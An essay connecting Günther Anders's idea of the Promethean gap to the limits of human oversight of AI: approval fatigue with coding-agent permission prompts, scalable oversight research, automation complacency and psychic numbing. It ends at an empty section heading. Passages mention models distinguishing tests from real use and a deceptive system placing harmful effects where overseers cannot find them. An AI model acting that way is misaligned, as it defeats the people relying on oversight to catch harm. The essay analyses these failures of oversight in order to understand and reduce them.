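# Günther Anders's Promethean Gap and the Limits of Human Oversight of AI

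## What Anders claimed and what overseers of AI are asked to do

The Promethean gap is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel and take responsibility for. The philosopher Günther Anders introduced the term in 1956 (in German, *prometheisches Gefälle*, sometimes translated as "Promethean discrepancy"), thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers rely on people to approve what their systems produce and do. If those people cannot adequately imagine the effects, their approval may protect much less than it seems to. Whether Anders's thesis applies to AI depends on what he claimed and what the approvers do.

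### Anders and the hydrogen bomb

Anders was born Günther Stern in Germany in 1902 and studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. He fled the Nazis in 1933 and spent fourteen years in exile in America before settling in Vienna in 1950. He became a prominent critic of mechanisation and campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he died in 1992. The first volume of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, was published in 1956, and its first full English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, in 2025. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) attributes part of the recent interest in him to worry about runaway technology, including AI.

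Anders argued that people can now make things whose effects are too large for them to imagine or feel. His main example was the hydrogen bomb. Engineers can build it and governments can order its use, yet neither can picture the result. "We can bomb hundreds of thousands into the ground but cannot sufficiently mourn them," he wrote in a passage that Dawsey quotes. Anders listed several such gaps: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body. In each, one human capacity has advanced while another has stayed the same. Pollman explains in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that the bomb is the extreme case because pressing a button could do more than any political or military purpose could require.

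Anders (1957) put rough numbers on the idea the following year in a newspaper essay, *Commandments in the Atomic Age*. He wrote that a person can at best repent killing one man and may be able to imagine killing ten, but can destroy a hundred thousand people without difficulty. He concluded that imagination and feeling, which normally hold people back from terrible acts, cannot do so when an act lies far outside their range: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." He considered politicians and generals exactly as incompetent in this respect as everyone else.

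### Scalable oversight

An overseer of AI is a person who rates a system's outputs, approves its actions or decides on its release. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers supervise AI systems well even when the systems do work that people cannot evaluate unaided. The term originally had a narrower meaning.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its designers would train it on the judgment of a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the room. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These checks mostly agree with the careful judgment, but where they differ, the robot learns to satisfy the quicker check. In this version, the problem comes from the user's lack of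 time and can arise even if the robot is no cleverer than the user.

By 2022 the emphasis had moved to ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Supervision here means labels, reward signals or critiques, and they expected the methods to grow out of existing training on human feedback. In a small experiment, people answered hard exam questions, or questions about a long story they had no time to read, with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results come from eight people and 100 questions per task, so they are a proof of concept at most. For a reader of Anders,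 the choice of measure is more interesting than the scores, because success meant giving the right answer and no participant had to respond to the size of a harm.

Recent work uses the term in both senses and extends it from training to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when oversight is worthwhile for systems whose work a human evaluator may be unable to judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents already in use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes supervision breaking down when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise. The many proposed remedies include debates between AI systems before a human judge and schemes that split a hard task into parts a person can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*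 (2026) finds it unclear whether these remedies work for research tasks that have no definite right answer.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. This makes the problem similar to its 2016 form, but with far more at stake.

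### Where people approve AI

People approve AI systems at three main points, and they see something different at each.

During training, overseers rate outputs. In the cleaning robot example again, the rater sees a tidy room and scores it well because she does not see the mess under the rug. One technique that Amodei and colleagues describe trains a second model to predict human ratings, then applies its predictions to cases nobody rated. A single careless score can therefore influence behaviour in many situations the rater never encountered, and her screen does not show how many.

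Once a system is running, people approve its actions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was built to ask its user before it ran a command or modified a file. (An automated check called auto mode has since become the default on several of the company's plans.) The user sees the command or the proposed change, but not what else depends on the file or how later steps will use the result. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Users who respond to permission prompts are therefore deciding about individual commands and file changes, the kind of decision they mostly leave to the agent.

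The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Whoever approves such a release sees test results and a description of the safeguards, but not what millions of users will try. Even the test results have become less informative, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release.

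The boundaries between these points are blurring. AI companies use their new models internally before releasing them, and Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that were not publicly deployed. A release decision comes too late to prevent those effects. They also report Anthropic's figure that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. On the scale used, a model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can meet that description without understanding the work.

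### Foreseeing, weighing and checking

To represent a consequence is to have an idea of it that is accurate enough, in kind and in size, to guide a decision. Overseers need to do three different things to form such an idea and let it influence their decisions, so it is not enough to say that they "cannot represent the consequences" of what they approve.

Suppose an AI agent asks permission to delete some old records from a hospital's database. The overseer has to check the request by reading it and noticing which records it covers. She has to foresee that the deletion will corrupt prescriptions, which requires knowing that the pharmacy's software still relies on those records. And she has to weigh the harm, treating an error that reaches 50,000 patients as much worse than one that reaches 50. She might do well at any of these and badly at the others. A meticulous reader may have no way of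 knowing about the pharmacy, and an official with an accurate casualty estimate may feel and act just as he would if the number were a thousand times smaller.

Anders writes mainly about weighing consequences. His progression from one victim to ten to a hundred thousand is a claim about the limits of repentance and imagination, and it would still hold if everyone knew the exact death toll in advance. He also touches on foreseeing consequences when he complains that action has shrunk to "a mere releasing", the setting off of something whose effect stays out of sight. He argues too that people mistake what kind of thing the bomb is when they call it a weapon, one more means to an end. But he says outright that mass murder is easy for more than technical reasons. He thinks it is easy largely because nobody can visualise it or take an emotional position towards it.

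Checking hardly comes into Anders's argument, yet some of the most striking evidence about AI overseers is almost entirely about checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop attending to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, as Willison recounts, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a mock environment where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have caught fewer commands than people with something to lose would. Even so, 13.6% is very low. It demonstrates a failure to look, or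 to look properly, because a tester who had stopped to read the command would not have needed an extraordinary imagination to refuse it.

Evidence of this sort supports Anders only with a further argument. One such argument is that people look carefully when something seems to matter, but effects beyond what they can feel do not seem to matter, so they stop looking. Another concerns the division of labour. Anders thought that modern people assign every problem to some field of competence, and soon come to believe they need not worry about problems they may not meddle with. An overseer who assumes that the engineers or the automated check will handle the problem would fit that description well.

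Either version might be true, but perhaps people stop checking simply because the last two hundred prompts were harmless. If repetition is the cause, attention should depend on how often the system has been wrong, whatever the stakes, whereas if the cause is that people don't feel the stakes, making them vivid should bring attention back even when the system has never been wrong.

### What would make the limit structural

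Few people dispute that overseers sometimes fail. Anders's thesis would be important for AI if it identified a structural limit on oversight, one that persists despite expertise, incentives and better tools, and grows as systems become more capable. The thesis can be tested against each part of this definition.

Expertise is the simplest factor to test, by giving specialists and lay people the same approvals to decide and seeing whether the specialists do better. Anders's position implies that they will not, at least at weighing consequences. It implies much less about foreseeing them. Given the same hospital records, a pharmacist would probably foresee more than a passer-by.

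A structural failure of oversight would persist even when overseers had a strong incentive to succeed, such as money, liability or the prospect of having to explain themselves. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, but the remedy they propose relies partly on incentives. Independent auditors would ask the responsible staff to explain a piece of work without AI assistance, and development of that work would stop if the staff could not. If such audits succeed, the loss of understanding that Bodkin and colleagues describe is serious but not structural.

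The effect of tools is harder to interpret, because a warning label, a summary or a second AI system might lead an overseer to the right decision without improving her picture of the consequences. Oversight would then have improved without narrowing the Promethean gap. People who think that overseers need not picture what they approve will count this as a success. A follower of Anders may reply that a decision made this way is no longer really the overseer's. Experiments on tools will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what oversight is for.

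The test of growth also needs care. Anders called the gap "daily growing", but that follows almost automatically from assuming that production expands and imagination does not. A wider gap matters for oversight only if decisions get worse. Someone who is equally unmoved by a hundred thousand deaths and by a million has a wider gap in the second case, but may decide no differently. The volume of AI-written code, by contrast, certainly grows with capability, but more reviewers or well-chosen samples might make it manageable. It would then pass the test of growth and fail the test of tools.

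These tests have to be run separately for foreseeing, weighing and checking, because a limit on one may not apply to the others. Anders's view does not commit him to structural limits. He told his readers to widen their imagination, violently if need be, and to break through what he called an "allegedly unbreakable frontier". A finding that practice enlarges people's concern would therefore be evidence against a structural limit on weighing, but not against his account of their ordinary condition.

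## The view that nobody can picture what they approve

Anders never set out his case step by step. He spread it over the 1956 book, the newspaper essay of the following year, and a set of theses that he wrote in 1959 after students at a Berlin seminar asked him for something to discuss. The theses appeared in English in 1962 as "Theses for the Atomic Age", and a recent Spanish edition, *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (Anders, 2019), reprints them with notes. Together the three texts contain roughly this argument:

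1. What people can produce, and therefore what they can destroy, grows without limit.
2. Imagination and feeling stretch very little.
3. People hold back from terrible acts largely because they can imagine and feel the effects.
4. An effect too large to imagine or feel provokes no reaction at all.
5. Modern work and technology hide from people the fact that they are acting.
6. Neither rank nor expertise exempts anyone.

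The larger the effects of a decision, therefore, the less there is to restrain whoever makes it.

All six premises are empirical, since facts about technology or people could disprove any of them. Anders supports them with examples and appeals to his readers' experience. *Appetite for destruction* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2019) describes his method as a "philosophy of exaggeration", so his figures for how many victims people can repent of killing (one) or imagine (ten) are best read as illustrations. His moral claims come later, in the remedy.

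### Why restraint should weaken

*Reflections on the H Bomb*, an excerpt from the 1956 book published in Dissent, opens with the claim that modern people now regard their own power, rather than God or nature, as infinite. Anders knew that this is not literally true of the bomb. He remarks in the theses that nobody can be deader than dead, so a country whose arsenal can already kill everyone gains nothing by enlarging it. His argument still works as long as people can produce more than they can imagine. A premise about growing power fits AI better than the bomb, because AI is still improving quickly.

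Anders calls modern people "inverted utopians" because they build things they cannot imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine a better world they cannot build. He thought some human faculties were less rigid than others, and Dawsey quotes a passage from the 1956 book on how their "elasticity" varies. Human extinction is also hard to imagine for a reason unrelated to the number of deaths. Someone in mourning imagines one person missing from a world that otherwise goes on, but to imagine the end of humanity, one has to take away the world from which people could be missing.

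The step from imagination to restraint is the weakest part of the argument. If feeling stops growing at ten deaths, an official planning a raid that will kill a hundred thousand people should still feel about as reluctant as someone about to kill ten, which is very reluctant. His restraint would be far too small for the deed, but no weaker than if he were killing ten. Anders makes the stronger claim that it is incomparably easier to eliminate a hundred thousand people by pressing a button than to kill one person.

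Anders reaches this view through the idea of the supraliminal. Psychologists had long recognised subliminal stimuli, which are too small to provoke a reaction. Anders proposed a counterpart, a stimulus so large that it provokes no reaction and sets off no braking mechanism. On this account, feeling shuts down when an effect is too large, rather than staying at its maximum. The difference would matter to an overseer of AI. If her feelings stayed at their maximum, she would still recoil from a catastrophe, though no more than from a serious accident. If they shut down, she might approve the catastrophe and refuse the accident. Psychologists have since tested how concern changes with the number of victims, and some of their experiments bear directly on which version is right.

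Anders's comparison cannot show whether a larger number of victims alone makes killing easier, because the method of killing changes too. He seems to imagine the killing of one person as face to face, while a hundred thousand are killed at a distance and by machine. Isolating the effect of number would require comparing a button that kills one person with a button that kills a hundred thousand. It is far from obvious that people would press the second button more readily.

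Restraint may also depend less on imagination and feeling than Anders thought. People refrain from terrible acts because of laws, habits, orders and fear for themselves. After 1945, no government used a nuclear weapon in war during Anders's lifetime, although the arsenals grew enormously. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of this, and leaders can imagine their own deaths without any special training. Anders could fairly answer that the United States bombed Hiroshima when nobody could retaliate in kind, and that this restraint could end any day. Even so, the record suggests that people can hold back from acts whose victims they cannot adequately mourn.

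### Work and button-pressing

Anders had a second argument for his conclusion, which depends less on the size of the effects. In the theses he argues that work has replaced action, and that the people Hitler employed in his extermination camps believed they had done nothing because they had done "nothing but work". Anders uses "work" to mean a task whose finished product the worker doesn't see and which is none of his business. Such work seems morally neutral whatever it produces, so a worker can do it diligently without consulting his conscience.

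Button-pressing goes further, because it removes even the effort that might remind someone that he is doing something. Pressing one button may set off a chain of mechanisms that ends in millions of deaths, which the person who pressed it neither foresaw nor imagined. Anders adds that such a menial operator may no longer be needed. He coined the word "schizotopia" for the separation between the place where the deed is done and the place where people suffer from it. He also writes that camouflage, which used to hide soldiers from the enemy, now keeps the person acting from seeing what he is doing.

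Paid raters of AI outputs fit this description of work rather well. They never see the finished model, and their employers do not expect them to worry about it. A programmer who answers an agent's permission prompt with a keystroke is closer to the button-presser.

An approver's job, however, includes refusing, unlike that of the operator in Anders's example, who is there to press the button. Companies introduce approval steps so that somebody will decide. Approving could still turn into work in Anders's sense, where people clear a stream of items whose consequences belong to someone else. If it does, adding more approvers will help very little.

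If the supraliminal is to blame for an approver's mistakes, she should handle small harms well and fail on the enormous ones, whereas an approver who has come to see her task as mere work should be about equally careless with both. Sorting wrongly approved requests by the size of the harm could help to tell these explanations apart.

### Leaders and experts

According to Anders, the philosopher Karl Jaspers supposed that the political and military leaders who control the bomb understand its danger better than ordinary people do. Anders found this irresponsible. His example was the West German chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who planned to equip the army with tactical nuclear weapons. When eighteen leading nuclear scientists publicly opposed the plan in April 1957, Adenauer replied that they were incompetent in such matters and should not meddle. Anders considered it proof of moral blindness to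 treat the end of the world as a specialist field.

Anders runs together a psychological claim, that leaders cannot picture the effects any better than other people can, and a political one, that no group may monopolise a decision on which everyone's survival depends. The Adenauer story illustrates the political claim but gives little support to the psychological one, since one complacent chancellor does not show that most generals or physicists are no better at picturing the effects. The political claim does not depend on the psychological one, because citizens would have a right to a say in whether they live even if generals had superb imaginations.

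Dawsey, writing for a socialist readership, objects that blaming the failure on human nature leaves out class and capital, and so obscures who benefits from a technology. Anders saw part of this danger himself. In a passage of the 1956 book that the Spanish editors quote, he says it would be absurd to claim that all of humanity had wanted, planned and built the bomb. He adds that phrases like "the suicide of humanity" give an excellent alibi to the few who actually control it. So he held only some people guilty, though he thought everyone shared the incapacity. Likewise, an AI company's executives may be no better than its customers at imagining what a new model will do, but they are responsible for releasing it.

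### Stretching the imagination, learning to fear

Anders's remedy begins with imagination, because he distrusted the senses. In the theses, he argues that they show people only what is near, while the effects of human acts now reach everywhere. He calls perception a "false witness". A visit to Hiroshima in 1958 strengthened this conviction. Van Munster and Sylvest report that the rebuilt city struck him as "the destruction of the destruction", because reconstruction had made it impossible to conceive of what had happened there. To do what Anders asks, an overseer who carefully reads every command on her screen would therefore also have to picture its effects elsewhere, on people she will never meet.

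Anders thought people lived in an age of inability to fear, almost the opposite of the "age of anxiety" they commonly spoke of. He told them to produce as much fear as the danger warranted and to frighten their neighbours too. This fear should not include fear of ridicule, should drive people into the streets and not under the bed, and should be felt on behalf of everyone, including generations not yet born.

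Anders expected this exercise to fail often, and perhaps always. But he thought the failures were useful, because someone who tries and fails to imagine the effects of an act has reason to be wary of starting anything else on that scale. This is the most practical idea in the theses, because it makes the inability to picture an effect a reason to withhold approval, and an overseer can follow that rule without a remarkable imagination. But she has to notice that she has failed, and it is easy to mistake a vague picture for an adequate one.

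### Owning only what one can answer for

As the last part of the remedy, Anders wrote in 1957 that people should "have and use only those things" whose built-in maxims could become their own maxims and so the maxims of a general law. He was adapting Immanuel Kant's test for the principles on which a person acts, and he applied it to instruments because he thought that people now treat one another according to the principles built into their tools. In his view, a high official in the atomic field who searched his own conscience would find nothing especially evil there, and ought instead to examine the bomb, whose principle is to destroy everyone indifferently. The theses say more simply that people should have and use only products for whose effects they can take responsibility, as if those effects were their own actions.

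Unlike the six premises, this is a moral claim, and no experiment could refute it. It is also hard to apply, because Anders does not say what it means to answer for an effect. If it means feeling remorse or satisfaction in proportion to the effect, the rule forbids far too much. Nobody can feel enough satisfaction to match a vaccine that saves ten million lives, but few people would refuse the vaccine for that reason. If it means only being willing to accept blame, a reckless company could satisfy the rule by signing a document. The most reasonable reading lies somewhere between these two.

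He also admitted that the rule comes too late for things that people already know how to make. Blueprints are indestructible, so even a world without a single bomb would still "have" the bomb. People must therefore resolve every day never to use it. For new technology, the rule applies during making and testing, well before anyone sells anything. Anders refused to call nuclear tests "experiments", because an experiment stays inside the laboratory and the fallout from these tests had already contaminated Japanese fishermen. More recently, Bodkin and colleagues made a similar point about AI incidents before public release.

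### The case of Claude Eatherly

In 1959 Anders thought he had found a man who was trying to respond to an enormous deed in the way Anders recommended. Claude Eatherly had commanded the Straight Flush, a weather aircraft that flew over Hiroshima ahead of the bomber on 6 August 1945. Eatherly checked for cloud cover and gave the "all clear" for visual targeting (Suri, 2025, *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on*). The bomber, the Enola Gay, then dropped the bomb. Some accounts, including an editors' note in the Spanish edition of the theses, wrongly say that Eatherly dropped it himself.

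After the war Eatherly attempted suicide, spent periods in psychiatric hospitals and committed forgery and armed robbery. In May 1959 Newsweek printed a psychiatrist's opinion that he was seeking punishment from society to atone for his guilt over Hiroshima. Anders wrote to him at the hospital in Waco, Texas, on 3 June, and the two exchanged letters until 1961. The Spectator (1962) traces the correspondence to the Newsweek story. Eatherly and Anders (1962) published the letters in America as *Burning Conscience*.

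In his first letter, which a website later reposted as *Guenther Anders on the consequences of a technologically fully integrated world* (2020), Anders told Eatherly that technology can now use people like screws in a machine. They take part in actions whose effects they cannot see or imagine, and which they could not approve of if they did imagine them, so they can become "guiltlessly guilty". Anders did not expect Eatherly to be able to feel enough remorse, and asked in one of the letters, "How should one repent 200,000?"

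Two American journalists later disputed the story. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case* reviews their books alongside the letters and finds fault with all three. It accuses Anders of turning Eatherly into "the archetypal martyr of our age" before the two men had met, based on unreliable magazine reports and Eatherly's even less reliable statements. In a 1964 book, William Bradford Huie portrayed Eatherly as an ordinary criminal and occasional schizophrenic who had learned that bizarre crimes brought him attention and lenient treatment. In 1967 Ronnie Dugger, who knew Eatherly, corrected some of Huie's charges and attributed Eatherly's involvement in the peace movement to a mixture of vanity and genuine concern. Commentary slightly prefers Dugger's version.

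The case is weak evidence for Anders whichever version is right. If Eatherly's guilt was genuine, at least one person reacted strongly to the destruction of a city, the reaction that the supraliminal is supposed to prevent. The other airmen fit the theory better. According to Commentary, most of those directly involved in the two atomic bombings seem to have been affected little more than they would have been by an ordinary raid. But airmen who agreed with Huie that the bombing was an ordinary act in a just war would have reacted the same way, however well they could picture its effects.

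The story is more instructive as an example of approval. Eatherly's task that morning was to check the weather, and he accurately reported that it was fine.

### Arendt and Jonas

Hannah Arendt, Anders's first wife, described a similar gap in the prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958), which the website Aphelis presents alongside his essay. She feared that people might become permanently unable to understand, "that is, to think and speak about", the things they can do, and would then need machines to think and speak for them. If know-how and thought became permanently separated, people would become "thoughtless creatures at the mercy of every gadget which is technically possible".

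Arendt was more tentative than Anders and said only that this might turn out to be true. She also had a different worry, that scientists could state and prove things in mathematics that nobody could express in ordinary speech, which is how citizens deliberate. An overseer has this problem when she approves working code that she could not explain to anyone, even if the code affects only a dozen people.

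Hans Jonas, who had also studied under Heidegger, argued in an essay included in *Philosophical Essays* (1974) that people's knowledge ought to match the scale of their actions' effects but cannot, because their ability to predict lags behind the technical knowledge that gives them power. He concluded that ethics must acknowledge this ignorance. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he drew from this the practical rule that people should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one when the stakes are high enough. Grelz argues that Anders's 1956 book anticipated the idea of global responsibility found in Jonas and Jaspers, and may have influenced both.

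Jonas and Anders both recommend fear. Jonas thinks it helps people who do not know what will happen to discover what they stand to lose, while Anders recommends it to people who already know what will happen and remain unmoved.

### Yudkowsky on inspecting an AI's output

The closest claim in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people cannot inspect the output of a system more capable than they are across many domains and determine whether the consequences will be good. The output has to pass through the real world, which is vast and partly unknown, before it has those consequences.

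Yudkowsky supports this with a dilemma. If people want a plan they could not have made themselves, the system's plan will rely on facts about the world that they do not know, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything it will do. If they could foresee all its effects, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. He adds that nobody could guarantee such foresight even about another human of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them.

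An overseer only has to rule out a plan's unacceptable effects, which may be a much smaller job than foreseeing all of them. Yudkowsky would reply that a deceptive system will put the unacceptable effects where she is least able to find them, so the argument is strongest when a system is working against its overseers. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejects the general pessimism, arguing that people can often check work they could not have produced.

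Yudkowsky's argument is about foreseeing a plan's consequences, while Anders's is about weighing them. If every plan came with a perfectly honest and reliable forecast, Yudkowsky's difficulty would disappear. An overseer who read that a plan would kill 300,000 people would refuse it, and she would not need to mourn them to do so. Anders's difficulty would remain, but it would matter mainly in decisions that involve a trade-off. Suppose one valuable new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 300,000 deaths, and another has the same chance of causing 3,000. The expected tolls are 300 deaths and three. An overseer who is equally concerned about both models will make the same decision about both, although the first is a hundred times as dangerous.

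The two limits also grow for different reasons. In Yudkowsky's account, oversight gets harder as the system comes to know more than its overseers. For Anders, the product's intelligence is irrelevant, and the limit applies even to a hydrogen bomb, which has none.

### Anders and the makers of AI

*Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (Schwarz, 2019) applies Anders directly to AI. Schwarz observes that public discussion presents intelligent machines as either an "incredible miracle" or an "incredible horror", and either way as something humans cannot master. She draws on the Promethean gap and on what Anders called "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside machines that perform better than they do. She wants to return attention to the responsibility of those who produce the technology. Like Anders, she argues that people must exercise their moral imagination so that their capacity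 for moral responsibility does not atrophy.

The idea that human faculties atrophy when machines take over decisions is a further empirical claim, beyond the premise that imagination stretches very little. Anders's argument needs only that these faculties stay the same while production advances rapidly. If they also atrophy, overseers should get worse with experience, and an organisation might need to leave some decisions to humans just for practice.

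Robert Bellafiore's more recent essay in Compact, *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World*, begins with employees of leading AI companies warning of an existential threat from the machines they are building. Bellafiore thinks Anders would not have been surprised. On this reading, the employees would know of the danger without feeling what they ought to feel about it, and an engineer might release a dangerous model as casually as a pilot flies a routine route.

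Anders offers a plausible explanation of why people state a terrible risk and then go back to work, but they may have other reasons. Some may believe that a less careful competitor would build the same system if they stopped, and others may think the benefits justify the risk. A person could hold either belief while picturing the catastrophe vividly. Supporting Anders's explanation would require evidence that these people would act differently if they felt the danger more strongly.

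Compact also gives up on restraining AI. It treats AI, like the bomb, as a given that people can respond to only by enlarging their moral imagination. Anders was less resigned about products that did not yet exist. His rule that people should have only what they can answer for would apply to the next AI model, whatever it implies for existing ones.

The comparison with the bomb works best for decisions to release a powerful model, where one approval may have enormous effects, and much less well for an AI agent's permission prompts. A programmer may approve hundreds of commands in a week, nearly all of them trivial, and any serious harm may come from how they combine. Each request is then too small to provoke a reaction. Anders called such things subliminal and thought psychologists already understood them.

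## The view that overseers' failures can be reduced by design

Well before there were AI agents, people supervised machines through long stretches of trivial events in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. Researchers who studied these operators describe several separate failings where Anders saw one gap. Operators lost skills they no longer used, stopped watching dials that rarely moved, and agreed with computers that were wrong. If each failing has its own cause, a designer may be able to remove that cause or work around it. Similarly, some psychologists who study how people value lives accept that feeling does not keep pace with the size of a harm, and they look for procedures for weighing harms that do not depend on feeling.

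### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how automating an industrial plant can make the human operator's job harder. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

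Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After years of watching the controller, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people learn it by acting on the plant and seeing what happens, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

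The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has had no such preparation. Something has probably gone wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual, and automation has left him out of practice.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working.

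She suggested practical solutions to most of these problems. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, the plant should shut itself down.

More practice would not solve one of the problems Bainbridge described. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor those decisions. He cannot check them in real time, so he can judge only whether they seem acceptable, although the company may have installed the computer because his judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If people must monitor the details, she wrote, the computer has to decide by methods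 and at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. An AI developer that took her advice would have to slow its agents down considerably, and so give up much of their usefulness.

For failures that happen within seconds, she wanted reliable automatic protection, whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide that protection and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Anders would have agreed, though he reached a similar conclusion without considering reaction times.

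### Why experts are complacent too

Training alone does not work well as a remedy for careless checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had usually treated separately. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it is usually right. Automation bias is accepting a system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead someone to miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or to follow a wrong recommendation.

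Parasuraman and Manzey's review explains complacency and automation bias mainly by how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when a person is doing several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one. The automated task seems able to run without supervision, so it gets less attention. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

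Anders held that expertise exempts nobody, and these results support him about checking, but the explanation is quite different from his. A pilot who neglects a reliable instrument because he is busy flying the aircraft is acting reasonably, since the instrument is usually right. Telling him to be careful changes neither his workload nor the instrument's record, but taking away some of his other tasks might help. Similarly, an employer who wants programmers to read permission prompts would probably do better to show them fewer prompts, at moments when they are not busy, than to train them.

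Reliability is a cause of complacency that is hard to design away, because developers want it. If people check less as errors become rarer, a more reliable agent will get less scrutiny. The agent could still be an improvement, unless its few remaining errors are much worse than the ones the developers eliminated.

### Valuing lives without relying on feeling

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), distinguishes two ways of weighing a harm. Intuitive valuation is fast and relies on feelings attached to images, so a harm seems as bad as it feels, while deliberate valuation relies on reasons. Someone who believes that all lives are equally valuable and deliberates will conclude that saving *N* lives is worth *N* times as much as saving one, or perhaps more, because a very large loss can destroy a community. Slovic argues from experiments on donations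 and policy choices that feeling follows neither rule, and may even weaken as the number of victims grows.

Slovic attributes to the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi a remark about nuclear war that Anders could have written: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." But Slovic draws a different lesson from it than Anders does. He thinks vivid stories can arouse feeling, but that this feeling is unreliable because it favours single victims and sensational events close to home, is hard to sustain, and is easily overridden by self-interest. He concludes that people should use deliberate judgement to create laws and institutions that will make them act properly when they feel very little.

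*Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2013) suggests how such institutions might work for genocide. The UN Security Council could authorise the use of force in advance, to take effect once atrocities reached a certain scale. In one illustration, ten deaths would automatically start an investigation and a hundred would give the investigators further powers. Governments could also have a duty to deliberate, modelled on environmental impact statements, which require an agency to consider a project's harm but do not forbid the project. A state that failed to respond to a genocide would have to publicly set out the costs and benefits of intervening, and justify its inaction again at regular intervals.

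A similar rule could govern the AI agent's request to delete old hospital records. Any deletion affecting more than a thousand patients might go to a second reviewer, and nobody would need to feel the difference between 50 patients and 50,000. But somebody has to estimate how many patients a deletion would affect. If nobody has foreseen that the pharmacy's software relies on those records, the estimate will be zero and the second reviewer will never see the request.

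Rules also work only if people follow them. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and Slovic concedes that states have mostly failed to honour it. The United States took forty years to ratify a weakened version. At its first chance to use the convention, to protect Iraq's rural Kurds, the Reagan administration sided with Saddam Hussein. Slovic attributes this to special interests, profit and politics, all of which can sway officials who are not numb to the killing. Approval steps for AI have one advantage over the convention, because an agent that needs permission must wait until its overseer acts, while a genocide continues if a numb government does nothing.

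Slovic apparently does not think that better procedures are enough for nuclear weapons. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, a 2026 summary of his recent work, recommends reducing the risk of use now while working to abolish the weapons. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. Deliberation may not restrain people much, then, because someone who carefully compared casualty estimates might also become more willing to accept nuclear use.

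### Oversight that wears down the overseer

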